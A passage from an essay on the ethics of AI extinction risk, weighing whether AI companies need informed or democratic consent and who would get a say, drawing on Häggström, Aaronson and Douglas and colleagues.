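The taxi driver asked all three of his passengers, and any one of them could say no. Häggström notes that if everyone affected by a large project had such a veto, there would be no large projects. But anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't fit decisions that affect a whole society.

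Using a company's products doesn't amount to consent either. A passenger who gets into a taxi agrees to the ordinary risks of driving but not to the driver jumping the car over a canal, and people who ask an AI model for a recipe have agreed to even less. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2 per cent may willingly accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction. But she can waive only her own right, and no one can impose the risk on her without imposing it on everyone else.

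Häggström would instead require democratic consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition held. He adds that the companies would need this consent even if there were no risk of extinction, because their success would disrupt every kind of work and transform society.

Aaronson mentions one reply to such demands, which is that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to introduce the printing press, electricity, cars or the internet, all of which caused enormous upheavals. This is a good answer to the complaint about upheaval, since people have no general right to have society stay as it is, but a weaker answer to the complaint about extinction, because those inventions didn't threaten to kill everyone. The closest precedent is probably nuclear weapons, which governments also built without asking most of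 the people they endangered.

How much a vote could achieve depends on what is wrong with imposing the risk. If each person has a right against it, a vote can at most help to justify overriding the rights of those who voted no. A vote would do more to answer the objection that imposing the risk dominates people. Douglas and colleagues argue that people with no say in decisions about an AI system that affects them depend on those who make the decisions, and so risk being dominated by them. Their examples are surgical robots and self-driving taxis, but the point applies more strongly to a system that might kill everybody. If voters could stop the companies, even those who lost the vote would no longer be at the mercy of a few executives.

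But it would matter who voted. The leading American companies answer to the US government, which governs only about one in 24 of the world's people. An American election could give these companies permission from their fellow citizens, but people in Nigeria or Indonesia would face the same chance of extinction without a vote. An international agreement would come closer to including them, though many governments don't represent their own people. Children, who have the most years of life to lose, would have no vote under either arrangement.
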